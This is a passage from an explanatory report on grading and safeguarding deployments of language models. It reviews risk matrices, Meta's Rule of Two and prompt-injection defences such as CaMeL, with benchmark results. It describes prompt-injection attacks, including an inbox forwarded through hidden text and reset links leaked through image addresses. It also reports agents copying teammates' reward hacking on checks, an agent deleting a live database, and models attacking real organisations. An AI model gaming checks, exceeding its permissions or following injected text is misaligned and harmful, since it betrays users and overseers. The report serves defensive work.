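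A deployer may not know that the model has changed. Some providers update the model behind a product name, and Anthropic's safeguards pass certain requests from Fable 5.1 to an older model. A deployer should choose a fixed version where possible, record which model answered each request, and ask the provider about any fallback model.

### New tools, memory and connections

A new tool can change either grade. If the companion chatbot gains the ability to search the web, strangers can write part of what it reads, so its input moves from user-written to third-party. If the email agent gains access to the company's bank account, its input stays the same but it could do more harm.

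Memory is easier to overlook because it builds up gradually. Suppose the CV-screening tool starts keeping notes on earlier applicants to make its scores more consistent. A hidden instruction in one CV could enter the notes and affect everyone who applies later. The notes could also collect enough personal information to make a leak much more harmful than at launch.

Connecting two systems can create a danger that neither had alone. The invoice sorter takes text from strangers, but its labels only choose a folder. A separate payment program moves money only when the accounts staff enter a fixed label. If an engineer connects the two to save the staff some typing, a stranger's invoice can trigger a payment. The original grades were correct for the separate systems, but they don't describe the combined one.

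The most open input sets the combined system's input grade, as it does for any single use. The consequence grade needs a fresh assessment, because the highest of the old grades may be too low. For example, one program might summarise confidential contracts for a company's lawyers, while another emails customers whatever text the staff give it. Separately, the worst they could produce is a bad summary or an embarrassing email, but together they could send the confidential terms to every customer.

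Agents may also behave differently in a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with six frontier models, in which 20,111 agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated.

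Rejecting the cheat helped only somewhat, since 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected it. The cheating also carried over to new problems. When agents were shown an empty record, 70% cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

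Vaid studied cheating on automated checks, so the results don't show that agents would also copy a teammate that leaked mail or deleted files. But they are a strong reason to test connected agents together. A deployer that finds a cheat should also remove it from any record other agents can read, because marking it as rejected isn't enough.

### Planning changes in advance

Repeating a full approval after every update would be slow and would discourage deployers from installing improvements. The FDA's partial solution for medical devices is the predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what risks they could bring. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative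 Artificial Intelligence* compares this with EU and UK rules, which also require controlled changes instead of ad hoc ones.

A deployer could write a similar plan for the symptom-advice chatbot. The plan might allow a newer version of the same model if it recognised the emergency in each of 300 new test conversations. That result would show with 95% confidence, by the rule of three, that the new version misses fewer than about 1% of emergencies like those in the test. The plan might also require the deployer to keep the old version ready for a month in case the new one performs badly. It would not allow the deployer to add a tool, a memory or a service for children without a new classification.

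Such plans work best for changes whose effects people can predict. A new language model may differ from the old one in ways that nobody thought to test for. If the plan for a coding agent tested only whether the agent refused to help with weapons, a replacement that cheats ten times as often could pass. The deployer also has to monitor what people do with the system, because a plan does nothing about users who bring new tasks to an unchanged system.

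Monitoring every system equally would waste effort. The Paragon Health Institute proposes focusing on medical AI whose output is unpredictable and which could cause meaningful harm to patients. Those devices would need either periodic retesting or continuous monitoring. This proposal resembles the two-factor scheme but uses unpredictable output instead of open input. Systems with open input often have unpredictable output, but a model can also behave unpredictably when its input is a closed form.

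### Events that should trigger a new classification

No published standard appears to list triggers for this two-factor scheme. The list below is a proposal, and its numbers are starting points that a deployer should adjust.

| Event | What may be out of date | What the deployer should do |
|---|---|---|
| The provider or deployer replaces the model, including any fallback model | Evidence | Repeat the tests before the change, or at once if it has already happened |
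| Someone adds a tool or widens a permission | Consequence | Regrade before switching it on |
| The system starts reading a new source, such as web pages or attachments | Input | Regrade, then test with hostile text from that source |
| The system gains a memory, or users start sharing one | Input and consequence | Find out who can write to the memory and what a leak would reveal |
| Another system starts using the output, or a label gets a new effect | Input and consequence | Grade the connected systems as one use |
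| Someone removes or weakens a human check or another safeguard | Consequence after controls, and evidence | Regrade as if the safeguard had never existed, and test what remains |
| The system reaches a more vulnerable group, or ten times as many people | Consequence | Check the worst harm and how many people one fault could affect |
| More than 1% of sampled requests fall outside the planned tasks | All grades and the legal tier | Either block those tasks or classify the system for them |
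| The provider or deployer changes the product's name, advertising or stated purpose | Legal tier | Check the law again, even if the software is the same |
| An incident, a near miss or a new type of attack occurs | Evidence, and sometimes consequence | Test for the same failure and look for harms the old grade left out |
| A year passes without a review | Possibly everything | Compare the written description with the running system |

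Most of these events begin with a decision, so the deployer can add a question to an existing process. The person approving a new permission can ask whether it lets the system affect anything new, and the person approving a new data source can ask whether it lets anyone new write what the model reads. If the answer is no, the grades usually stay the same and the deployer only needs to repeat the tests.

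A change in what users ask for is harder to notice because nobody in the organisation decides to make it. A company might introduce an assistant for drafting letters and discover a year later that its managers use it to choose whom to dismiss. Reading a random sample of 300 requests each month would probably reveal such a use if it made up more than about 1% of requests. If the requests contain private information, an automated tool could sort them by subject first, so that staff read only the few that don't fit the planned use. A rarer use could still go unnoticed, so staff also need an easy way to report one without getting the person who tried it into trouble.

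## Can input and consequence be combined into classes without misranking uses?

Staff need a single class to know what a use requires, so an organisation has to combine the input grade with the consequence grade. The obvious methods are to multiply the grades or look them up in a coloured table, but either can rank a dangerous use below a harmless one. Some security engineers use a simpler method and forbid certain combinations.

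### Rules that forbid a combination

*The Rule Of 2*, in *Chromium Docs*, is a guideline for people who write code for Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome. Their code may do at most two of three things: handle untrustworthy input, use a programming language, such as C++, that permits memory errors, and run with high privilege, meaning it can do much of what the computer's owner can do. The rule dates from 2019, according to Willison (2025).

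The browser's security team generally rejects a new feature that has all three properties. The programmer can then switch to a safer language, run the code in a sandbox (a sealed-off process with few permissions), or accept data only from a source that software can verify.

Input is untrustworthy under this rule if its format is complicated or its source is untrustworthy. Format and source also determine the input grade. A programmer can sometimes simplify the format. For example, a downloaded image has a complicated format that might conceal an attack, so a sandboxed process can convert it into a plain grid of pixels before a more privileged program reads it. The invoice sorter does something similar when it turns a stranger's invoice into one of ten labels.

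Prompt injection has no complete fix, so language models have no equivalent of a safer programming language. Every use of a model therefore already has one of the three properties and may add only one of the other two, untrustworthy input or high privilege. This is a crude version of the two-factor scheme, with two grades for each factor.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns about a different combination. An attacker can steal data through an agent that can access private data, reads content that strangers can write, and can send information out. Developers easily overlook the last feature. An agent can leak data just by loading an image or showing a link that the user clicks, because the web address can carry stolen text. One connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, had all three features by itself. It could read public reports that an attacker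 had filed, open private code, and publish changes that revealed it.

The trifecta covers only the theft of data, so it would miss an agent that deletes a database without sending anything out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) draws on both earlier rules and covers more kinds of harm. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

- It can process untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
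- It can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must not act autonomously. At a minimum, a person must approve its actions or the developer must provide another reliable check.

Meta gives three ways to make an email agent comply. The agent could read mail only from trusted senders, or work in a test environment with no real data. It could also keep reading everyone's mail but need a person to approve any draft to an untrusted recipient. The last option preserves most of the agent's usefulness.

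An agent's properties can also change partway through a session. For example, an agent might research a subject on the web, permanently lose the ability to communicate externally, and then open the company's internal files. It would also have to lose the ability to change those files, because hidden text from the web could still influence it.

### What the Rule of Two leaves out

Meta's original diagram labelled an agent "safe" if it had untrustworthy input and the power to change things but no access to anything sensitive. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) praised the rule but objected to this label because such an agent can still do harm. Suppose an agent reads public comments and updates a company's website. A hidden instruction in a comment could make it publish a fraudster's bank details, even though it has no access to private data.

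Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive" covers any system that matters for the user's security, even if nothing in it is private. Under that definition, an agent without sensitive access could change things only in a sandbox or somewhere equally harmless. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

The reply answers the objection, but it makes the rule depend on someone's judgement of which systems matter. That judgement is a consequence grade with only two values. A deployer who takes "sensitive" to mean "confidential" would let the website agent run unsupervised.

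Of the six example uses, the email agent and the coding agent have all three properties, so the rule correctly requires supervision for them. It doesn't require supervision for the symptom-advice chatbot, because the chatbot can't change anything or contact anyone except the patient, yet a wrong answer could kill someone. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or against attackers making it give misinformation.

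Even an agent that can act may pass the Rule of Two too easily. One of Meta's examples is a coding agent that changes production systems without a person approving each step. It complies because filters remove data from untrusted authors before the agent reads it. But an agent can do damage without an attacker, as the Replit agent did when it deleted a live database. The Rule of Two is therefore a good minimum requirement for agents that read strangers' text, but it can't replace a consequence grade.

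### Schemes that cross two factors

*Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a matrix that combines autonomy with impact. Autonomy has four levels: the model improves a person's own work, suggests actions for approval, acts while a person watches, or acts alone. Impact is low, medium or high, depending on how severe the consequences of a wrong output could be. Each combination has one of four risk levels, from minimal to high.

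In Otten and colleagues' paper, a tool that checks engineering requirements and suggests better wording is low-risk because an engineer approves each change, although a mistake could affect later design work. A tool that tells people with little legal training whether a law applies to them is high-risk. Although it only produces text, they rate it as fully automated because its users can't check the answer. Their rating is more realistic than IMDRF's autonomy scale for medical software, which puts the symptom-advice chatbot at the lowest level because a patient considers the advice before acting on it.

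Autonomy is still no substitute for input openness. An email agent that reads only colleagues' messages can be as autonomous as one that reads everybody's, and can do as much damage with the same tools. Both would have the same risk level, although strangers can attack only the second. Otten and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework needs further validation.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC combine a different pair of factors in their technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). The report concerns functional safety, the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. A machine's emergency stop is an example of such a protective function (Egawa and Mariani, *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, 2022). TR 5469 sorts uses of AI by their final impact on the system, and AI technologies by how well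 they can comply with existing safety standards. It then describes the relative risk of each combination.

Compliance is easiest to show when a known scientific relationship explains why an input leads to an output, and it is hard to show for language models because nobody has such an explanation. All six example uses would therefore probably rate badly on the technology factor, so only the impact factor would distinguish them. Input openness is more informative here because a deployer can check every saved answer to a closed form even if nobody understands how the model produced it.

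ISO/IEC also defines harm only as injury or damage to health, property or the environment, so the report offers little guidance on unfair hiring. It discusses malicious inputs as a separate property to consider. The same committee has been drafting a successor, the technical specification TS 22440.

None of these schemes is a mature certification system. As recently as July 2026, *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) said that researchers should work towards a framework for AI agents comparable to the graded certification of aircraft and cars.

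### How a risk matrix misranks

Otten and colleagues' matrix resembles an ordinary risk matrix, which has likelihood along one side, severity along the other, and a risk level in each cell. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that such matrices can rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

Suppose a company scores input openness and consequence from 0 to 1 and calls any score above 0.5 "high". A use is high-risk if both scores are high, medium-risk if one is, and low-risk if neither is. The figures below are invented.

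| Use | Likelihood | Severity | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot | 0.51 (high) | 0.51 (high) | High risk | 0.51 × 0.51 = 0.26 |
| An agent | 0.49 (low) | 0.99 (high) | Medium risk | 0.49 × 0.99 = 0.49 |

Expected loss is likelihood multiplied by severity, which gives the average harm over many repetitions. The agent's expected loss is almost twice the chatbot's, but a company using the matrix would deal with the chatbot first, because the matrix treats 0.49 and 0.51 as very different and 0.51 and 0.99 as the same.

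Adding rows and columns makes these errors smaller but can't eliminate them. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that risks with the same expected loss lie on a curve, while cell edges are straight. The curve therefore has to cut through cells, and some risks end up on the wrong side of an edge.

The problem is worse when the more severe harms are also the less likely ones. Suppose the likelihood and severity of every use add up to 0.75. A use with scores of 0.65 and 0.10 is classed as medium-risk and has an expected loss of 0.065. A use with scores of 0.35 and 0.40 is classed as low-risk, but its expected loss is 0.14. Every medium-risk use in this example has a lower expected loss than every low-risk one, so the matrix ranks them less accurately than random guessing would.

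Language model uses may well follow a similar pattern, because organisations tend to restrict the systems they fear most. A hospital might restrict its coding agent to text from hospital staff but let anyone type to its parking chatbot.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested the criticism on Canadian data about 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. The more severe infections were rarer (correlation −0.81), but the matrix still separated the medium risks from the low ones correctly. They found the predicted misranking only after adding invented infections that followed the same general pattern. However, the low-risk category contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000, so the matrix gave little help in choosing among them.

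Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that matrices can inform decisions but shouldn't determine them. That seems right when people have reasonable estimates of likelihood and severity. Even then, many people find matrices hard to use. In a study described in the Winton Centre's *The Risk Matrix*, members of the public using a matrix identified the worse risk correctly in only 7 of 18 comparisons.

### Why input openness is not a probability

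Input openness describes who can determine the input, not how often the output is wrong, so it is not a reliable substitute for likelihood in a risk matrix. More open systems often do fail more often, but a model that takes input only from a closed form can produce a harmful answer every time if it has learned a prejudice or a wrong fact, and an agent that reads the whole web might never encounter an attack.

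How often attackers try depends largely on what they could gain. A student's inbox and a finance director's get the same grade for input openness because both accept third-party input, but criminals have much more reason to write to the director.

Multiplying the grades makes the mistake worse. The grades from 1 to 4 only put uses in order, so a grade of 4 isn't necessarily twice as high as a grade of 2. Krisper (2021) explains in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that multiplication isn't defined on this kind of scale.

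A program that uses a closed form to recommend drug doses for a whole country has an input grade of 1 and a consequence grade of 4, so its product is 4. The invoice sorter has the reverse grades and the same product. Multiplying the grades therefore gives the same score to a use that risks a national dosing error and one that risks a week of misfiled bills.

The results also depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers for the grades. Suppose a tool summarises nurses' notes for doctors, and a wrong summary could kill a patient. With in-house input and severe consequences, it scores 2 × 3 = 6, below the CV-screening tool's 4 × 2 = 8. If the four consequence grades were numbered 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, they would stay in the same order, but the summariser would score 200 and the CV tool 40, reversing their ranking.

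Choosing a matrix's colours carefully doesn't solve this problem either. Cox worked out rules that keep the top and bottom categories consistent with expected loss. According to Eight to Late, a matrix that follows these rules must put everything in its lowest likelihood row into the lowest risk category, whatever the severity. That makes sense for likelihood, since events in that row may almost never happen. If the row stood for closed input instead, the national dosing program would be in the lowest category even if no one had checked its doses.

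Krisper would replace matrices with estimates of actual frequencies and losses, given as ranges to show the uncertainty. This works well for accidental errors on in-house documents, where last year's error rate helps predict next year's. It works much less well for attacks, because their frequency can rise suddenly when somebody publishes a working one.

### A procedure instead of a matrix

The following procedure is a proposal, not an adopted standard. It assigns the class by consequence and uses input openness to determine what evidence a deployer needs before it can claim a lower class. The grades are never multiplied.

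1. List everything the model reads, everything its output can affect, and everyone who relies on it. Record the input grade.
2. Assume the worst output. If the input is closed and someone has checked a saved answer for every possible input, this is the worst saved answer. In all other cases, it is the most harmful output that the format and tools allow.
3. Grade the consequence of that output before counting any controls.
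4. Look for controls that would limit the harm even if the model produced that output. Give credit only to those that are independent of the model and have passed the tests for the input grade.
5. Grade the consequence that remains. This is the class, from 1 to 4. Record it with the input grade and the original consequence grade.

The second step follows the medical rule of assuming that software will fail. The fourth has a precedent in functional safety, where Egawa and Mariani describe backing up an AI component with a simpler non-AI function, or having a supervisor keep the component's actions within safe limits. They use voting among several AI components only when neither option exists. Voting is particularly weak protection for language models, because the same hidden text may make all of them fail.

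| Input grade | Evidence that can earn a control credit |
|---|---|
| 1. Closed | A check of every possible input |
| 2. In-house | An error rate from a sample that resembles the real work |
| 3. User-written | The same error rate, plus tests by attackers who adapt to the control |
| 4. Third-party | All of the above for user-written input, with attacks hidden in the content the model reads |

Suppose a clerk approves the output of two systems that are identical except that one takes in-house input and the other reads strangers' documents. If the clerk catches almost every honest mistake in a realistic sample, that may justify a lower class for the in-house system. To justify a lower class for the other system, the clerk must also pass a test with deliberate forgeries. Open input can therefore keep a use in a higher class even when no one knows how likely an attack is.

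Some controls are easier to test than the model they protect. A mail server that checks only the recipient's address has closed input, even if the agent sending the message can read any web page. The deployer can test the server's rule by the standard for closed input, as long as nothing in the message can change the rule.

The procedure also gives a sensible result for the dosing program, which starts in class 4, three classes above the invoice sorter. If the form allows 100,000 different inputs, a pharmacist who spent one minute on each saved answer would need about 1,670 hours, or most of a working year, to check them all. The program could then move to a lower class, because its worst output would be the worst dose the pharmacist had approved. For a national service, a year of one pharmacist's time seems reasonable, although a second pharmacist should check the answers too.

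### The six uses

The table applies the procedure to the six example uses, each with a control that a deployer might propose.

| Use | Input | Consequence before controls | Proposed control | Does it earn credit? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice sorter | Third-party | 1 | None | Not needed | 1 |
| CV-screening tool | Third-party | 2 | A recruiter makes the decision | No, because nobody reads the low-ranked CVs | 2 |
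| Symptom-advice chatbot | User-written | 3 | A program looks for emergency words | No, because patients it misses could die | 3 |
| Companion chatbot | User-written | 3 | A second model looks for suicidal messages | No, because the same message may mislead both models | 3 |
| Email agent | Third-party | 3 | A filter looks for hidden instructions | No, because adaptive attackers can defeat filters | 3 |
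| Coding agent | Third-party | 4 | An instruction forbids changes to live systems | No, because the agent can still make them | 4 |

None of these controls qualifies for credit, so each class matches the original consequence grade. The controls may still be worth having because they can make the harm less likely.

A stronger control would change the result. Suppose one of the invoice sorter's labels can trigger a payment, which raises the sorter's consequence grade to 2. The accounting software, however, pays an invoice only if the supplier, amount and bank account match an order that staff entered earlier. A stranger can write anything in the invoice but can't create the order. If the company has tested this check, the worst remaining outcome is probably paying a genuine bill too early, and the sorter can return to class 1.

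### A borderline email agent

Suppose a company configures its mail server to deliver the email agent's messages only to colleagues and a fixed list of customers. This rule seems to stop strangers from using forwarded password-reset links to get into the employee's other accounts, so the company wants to move the agent from class 3 to class 2.

That depends on whether the agent has another way to send information out. If the employee's mail program automatically loads images in the agent's summaries, hidden text could make the agent add an image whose web address contains the reset link. The program would then send the link to the attacker's server while trying to fetch the image. The attacker would get into the accounts even though the mail server's rule worked, so the agent should stay in class 3.

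If the company also blocks these images and any links the agent writes, the worst remaining harm is probably a forged message to a colleague, such as a request to pay a fake invoice. A large company could recover from the loss, so class 2 is reasonable. If the loss would put a small firm out of business, the same agent with the same controls would remain in class 3.

Careful people could still disagree about this case. One might count the finance department's usual checks on payment requests as a control, while another might first want to see them tested against convincing forgeries. Cox similarly criticizes risk matrices because different users may give the same risk opposite ratings. A deployer can settle such disagreements by using the higher class until someone produces evidence for the lower one.

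### What the procedure handles badly

The procedure ranks uses by their worst remaining harm, so it can still misrank them by expected loss. For example, a small clinic's chatbot may be in class 3 because it could give fatal advice once in 200 years, while a CV-screening tool that unfairly rejects 500 people every year may be in class 2. The chatbot's higher class is appropriate for deciding how carefully to check it before launch, but would be a poor reason to spend the whole safety budget on it. To divide the budget, an organisation should estimate how often each harm happens.

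Assuming the worst output can also put too many chatbots in class 3. A museum's chatbot that answers questions in free text could in principle encourage a suicidal visitor to die. The museum could reasonably argue that hardly anyone would turn to the chatbot for help with suicidal thoughts, so the harm isn't credible. This argument is convincing for a chatbot with a few hundred visitors a week but much less so for a general assistant with millions of users, and the procedure doesn't set the number of users at which the argument fails. The museum could avoid the question by making the model choose from prewritten replies.

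Combining ratings into classes can also underrate small harms that affect many people. Krisper repeats an example from Cox in which one machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, the small leaks would be a medium risk and the large one a high risk. But the small leaks add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the large one.

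Harms to people are harder to add up than ounces of fuel, which are all the same. Vatanpour and colleagues quote an international standard, according to which no particular number of low risks is equivalent to a medium one. The rule proposed earlier, which raises the consequence grade when one fault could affect more than a million people, departs from this principle for practical reasons. It also helps only if someone knows the total. If 10,000 companies each spend two hours a week fixing the same invoice sorter's mistakes, each will correctly put it in class 1, even though together they lose 20,000 hours a week, the work of about 500 full-time employees.

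The procedure is probably worst at finding discrimination, because it looks for one terrible output, while discrimination may consist of many outputs that each look acceptable. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, 100 of them have a career break, and the CV-screening tool shortlists 20. If the applicants with breaks are as well qualified as the others, a fair tool would shortlist about two of them, but it would shortlist none about 12% of the time by chance (0.9²⁰).

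If none appeared on the shortlists for ten such jobs, the probability of that happening by chance would be less than one in a billion. An employer with one vacancy therefore can't tell whether the tool is unfair, but a provider that can compare many employers' results can easily find out. The provider should have to make that comparison whatever the tool's class.

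## Which safeguards suit each class, and how well do they work?

Some safeguards reduce the worst harm a use can do, while others only make that harm less likely. If a bank limits payments from an agent's account to $500 a day, the agent can't lose more than that in a day, however badly it behaves. A filter that stops 99% of hostile emails still leaves the whole account at risk from the other 1%, so only the payment limit justifies putting the use in a lower class.

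| Safeguard | Examples | What it changes | Can it lower the class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower input | Forms with fixed choices, approved senders | Who can attack, and how much testers can check | Only if someone has checked the answer to every possible input |
| Separating text from decisions | A model without tools reads strangers' mail and returns a date or a label | What hostile text can influence | Yes, for actions the text can no longer influence |
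| Limits on actions | Fewer tools, spending caps, sandboxes, undo | The worst possible harm | Yes |
| Human approval | An employee confirms each payment | The chance that a bad action goes ahead | Only if reviewers pass tests with realistic errors and deceptions |
| Detection and recovery | Alerts, automatic shutdown, backups | How long the harm lasts and how far it spreads | Sometimes, if the response is faster than the harm |

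*SoK* (2026), a survey of agent security, recommends permissions and sandboxes to limit the impact of a failure, and human review to catch what other measures miss.

### How CaMeL handles an email

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) is the best-known design for separating untrusted text from decisions. Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains it using a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. Unlike an ordinary agent, CaMeL fixes the plan before any model reads the email.

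1. A planning model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the last email, finds Bob's address in it and sends the reminder to that address.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. It fetches the email but never shows it to the planning model.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address. The software accepts only something in the form of an email address.
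4. The software records that the address came from an email, which a stranger may have written.
5. Before sending the reminder, the software applies a rule that mail may go only to trusted recipients. If the address is on the user's list, the reminder goes out. If it isn't, the software can ask the user.

If the email also contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox, the planning model never receives the instruction, and the second model can't forward anything. The second model could still return the wrong address, so CaMeL also needs the rule about recipients.

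CaMeL controls a model's actions much better than the text it writes. If the user asks for a summary of the email, a stranger's text can still distort the summary. The design therefore suits the email agent far better than the symptom-advice chatbot. Someone also has to write and update the rules, and users who must approve too many messages may start approving everything.

### What separation costs

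*Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) and *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) both tested CaMeL alongside their own designs. Both used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, messaging, banking and travel tasks in which attackers hide instructions in what the agent reads. The table shows how many attacks succeeded and how many tasks the agent completed when not under attack.

| Design | Model behind the agent | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
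|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| CaMeL | GPT-4.1 | 0.2% | 38.0% |
| Kairos | GPT-4.1 | 2.7% | 85.1% |
| No protection | Average of 15 downloadable models, mostly small | 16.7% | 59.4% |
| CaMeL | The same 15 | 0.14% | 24.9% |
| CapLite | The same 15 | 0% | 28.1% |

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack, but the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks as the unprotected agent. With small models, part of this loss comes from faulty code rather than from security restrictions. The planning model has to write a working program, and for 8 of the 15 models, more than 15% of the programs wouldn't run. CaMeL also used about 94,000 tokens per task, more than three times as many as the unprotected agent used.

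Rules about where data came from further reduce the share of tasks completed. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) tested a similar design with and without such rules. Turning them on cut completion from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because the software rejected plans that used outside information in an important action. For example, an agent that pays an invoice normally needs the account number on it, but a stranger may have written that number.

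In the same test, fixing the plan in advance had already reduced successful attacks to four in 949. The rules stopped those four, but the agent lost almost half its usefulness. The test doesn't capture the rules' full benefit, because its attackers mostly try to give the agent new instructions, while the rules also protect against a stranger who supplies a false account number. A company whose agent makes payments should probably accept the loss of usefulness.

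Better engineering can recover only some of the usefulness lost to strict rules. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which the size of this loss depended strongly on how agents and tools were arranged. No arrangement fully prevented the loss, because restrictions on one piece of data spread to everything the system derives from it.

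The benchmark figures may overstate the loss in a real office, because the tests had no user to approve blocked actions. A task counted as failed even if it stopped at a question that a user could have settled with one click. However, such questions caused only 8–12% of CapLite's failures, so most of the lost tasks would have failed even with a user present.

### Six design patterns

CaMeL is one example of a more general approach. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six designs based on the principle that untrusted text must not be able to trigger a consequential action:

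- **Action selector:** the model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never reads their results.
- **Plan then execute:** the agent fixes its list of actions before it reads outside content.
- **Map-reduce:** a separate model reads each document and returns something as narrow as "yes" or "no".
- **Dual model:** a model with tools directs a model without tools, and passes on its output without reading it.
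- **Code then execute:** the agent writes a program in advance, as in CaMeL.
- **Context minimisation:** the system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its final answer.

Map-reduce, in which a separate model reads each CV, suits the CV-screening tool because hidden text in one CV can change only that applicant's score. That applicant could still unfairly overtake others.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expected that fixing an email assistant's plan "would not decrease utility for most use cases". The 2026 results suggest that was too optimistic, at least for designs that also check where each value came from.

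### Newer separating designs

CapLite avoids CaMeL's problem with broken programs. Before it reads any outside content, the planning model lists the messages, payments and other changes it intends to make. Ordinary software then allows each one only if the user's request states the recipient, amount or other critical detail, or the user confirms it. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded, and CapLite needed less than a fifth of CaMeL's tokens.

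Xu and colleagues also tested defences in which the agent's own model writes the permissions that software then enforces. One such defence let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models. Deployers should therefore write the permissions themselves or derive them from fixed rules.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) give separation a firmer theoretical basis in *The LLMbda Calculus*. They built an agent in a small programming language that tracks the source of every value, and used a computer to check their proofs that the tracking is sound. Only 2 of 1,296 attacks on the agent succeeded in AgentDojo's banking tasks. The agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL does with its policy checks switched off. Switching those checks on halves CaMeL's usefulness. The proofs show that the software enforces its rules, but people still have to decide which actions the rules should forbid.

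Kairos preserves more usefulness by delaying decisions. The agent keeps working on a copy of its files while Kairos holds back any doubtful change or message until just before it would become irreversible. By then, later steps may have revealed what the action was for. In runs without an attack, fixed rules approved 83% of the actions, and a second language model judged the rest.

That second model is the weak point, because it reads text that strangers wrote. When an attacker tailored the hidden instructions to the defence, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% against an unprotected agent. The judging model therefore shouldn't count towards placing a use in a lower class. Hempel and colleagues also tried refusing every action the fixed rules couldn't approve, which cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 85.1% to 42.7%. For now, strong guarantees seem to reduce an agent's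 usefulness by about half.

The loss may be greater for open-ended work, where the agent learns what it has to do as it goes. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested several defences on such tasks. The best of them, Meta SecAlign, completed about 80% of tasks under attack on the AgentDojo benchmark but only 53.4% on the open-ended ones. The success rate of attacks against it rose from 1.9% to 9.0%.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen have a similar problem, because they normally look at the screen before each step. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write alternatives in advance for whatever the screen might show. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models, but false information on the screen could still lead it into a harmful part of its own plan. A coding agent that investigates unfamiliar faults would probably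 lose more performance, so deployers will have to rely mainly on limiting what it can change.

### Limits on actions

The simplest limit is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. *The Same Zero* (2026) shows that this can make an agent much less useful if the model chooses its own tools. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, limiting the agent to tools it had selected in advance stopped every attack but cut the share of tasks it completed from 86.6% to 25.0%.

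A check on each proposed action did much better, letting through 0.5% of attacks while keeping usefulness at 79.7%. All three successful attacks changed the user's password, so a deployer could have prevented them by removing the password-change tool. People who set up an agent for a known job can usually choose its tools better than a model that has to predict which ones it will need at the start of every task.

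Software can also limit where an agent's actions have an effect. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) does this with rules that don't depend on recognising an attack. One requires every recipient, bank account or web address to appear in the user's request or the organisation's directory. Another allows deletions, cancellations and password changes only if the request contains a matching word.

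A spending cap needs to cover the total as well as each payment. With only a $500 limit per payment, an agent could spend $50,000 by making 100 payments. The bank or accounting software should enforce the cap, so that it doesn't depend on the agent following an instruction.

Sandboxes and undo functions need testing before they can justify a lower class. In the 2026 incidents where Claude models attacked real organisations, a configuration error had left a supposedly isolated system online. Undo works well for deleted files if the agent can't empty the folder that holds them, but it can't reverse the leak of a contract. A delay before sending can prevent the leak, but only if someone checks the message before it goes out.

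### When does human approval work?

An approval step is easy to add, and many organisations treat it as the last safeguard. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people make these approval decisions by asking 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's proposed actions. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the proposals broke a restriction the user had set.

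For example, a user might allow an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent then asks to send the auditor a report that contains the raw invoice data. Nobody could spot this error from the recipient and file name alone, because both look right.

The volunteers worked in four groups of 20, each with a different approval screen.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
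|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's restriction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

With the ordinary prompt, reviewers approved more than half of the unsafe actions. They approved far fewer when they were given more information. Organising that information better may have helped further, but the study was too small to be sure, and the adjusted difference between the two more informative screens could plausibly be zero.

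Even with the best screen, reviewers let through about one unsafe action in four and refused one safe action in seven. If their decisions were independent, an attacker who got ten unsafe requests to them would have a 94% chance of at least one approval (1 − 0.758¹⁰). Approval this reliable helps catch occasional mistakes, but it isn't enough to justify a lower class for an agent that strangers can attack.

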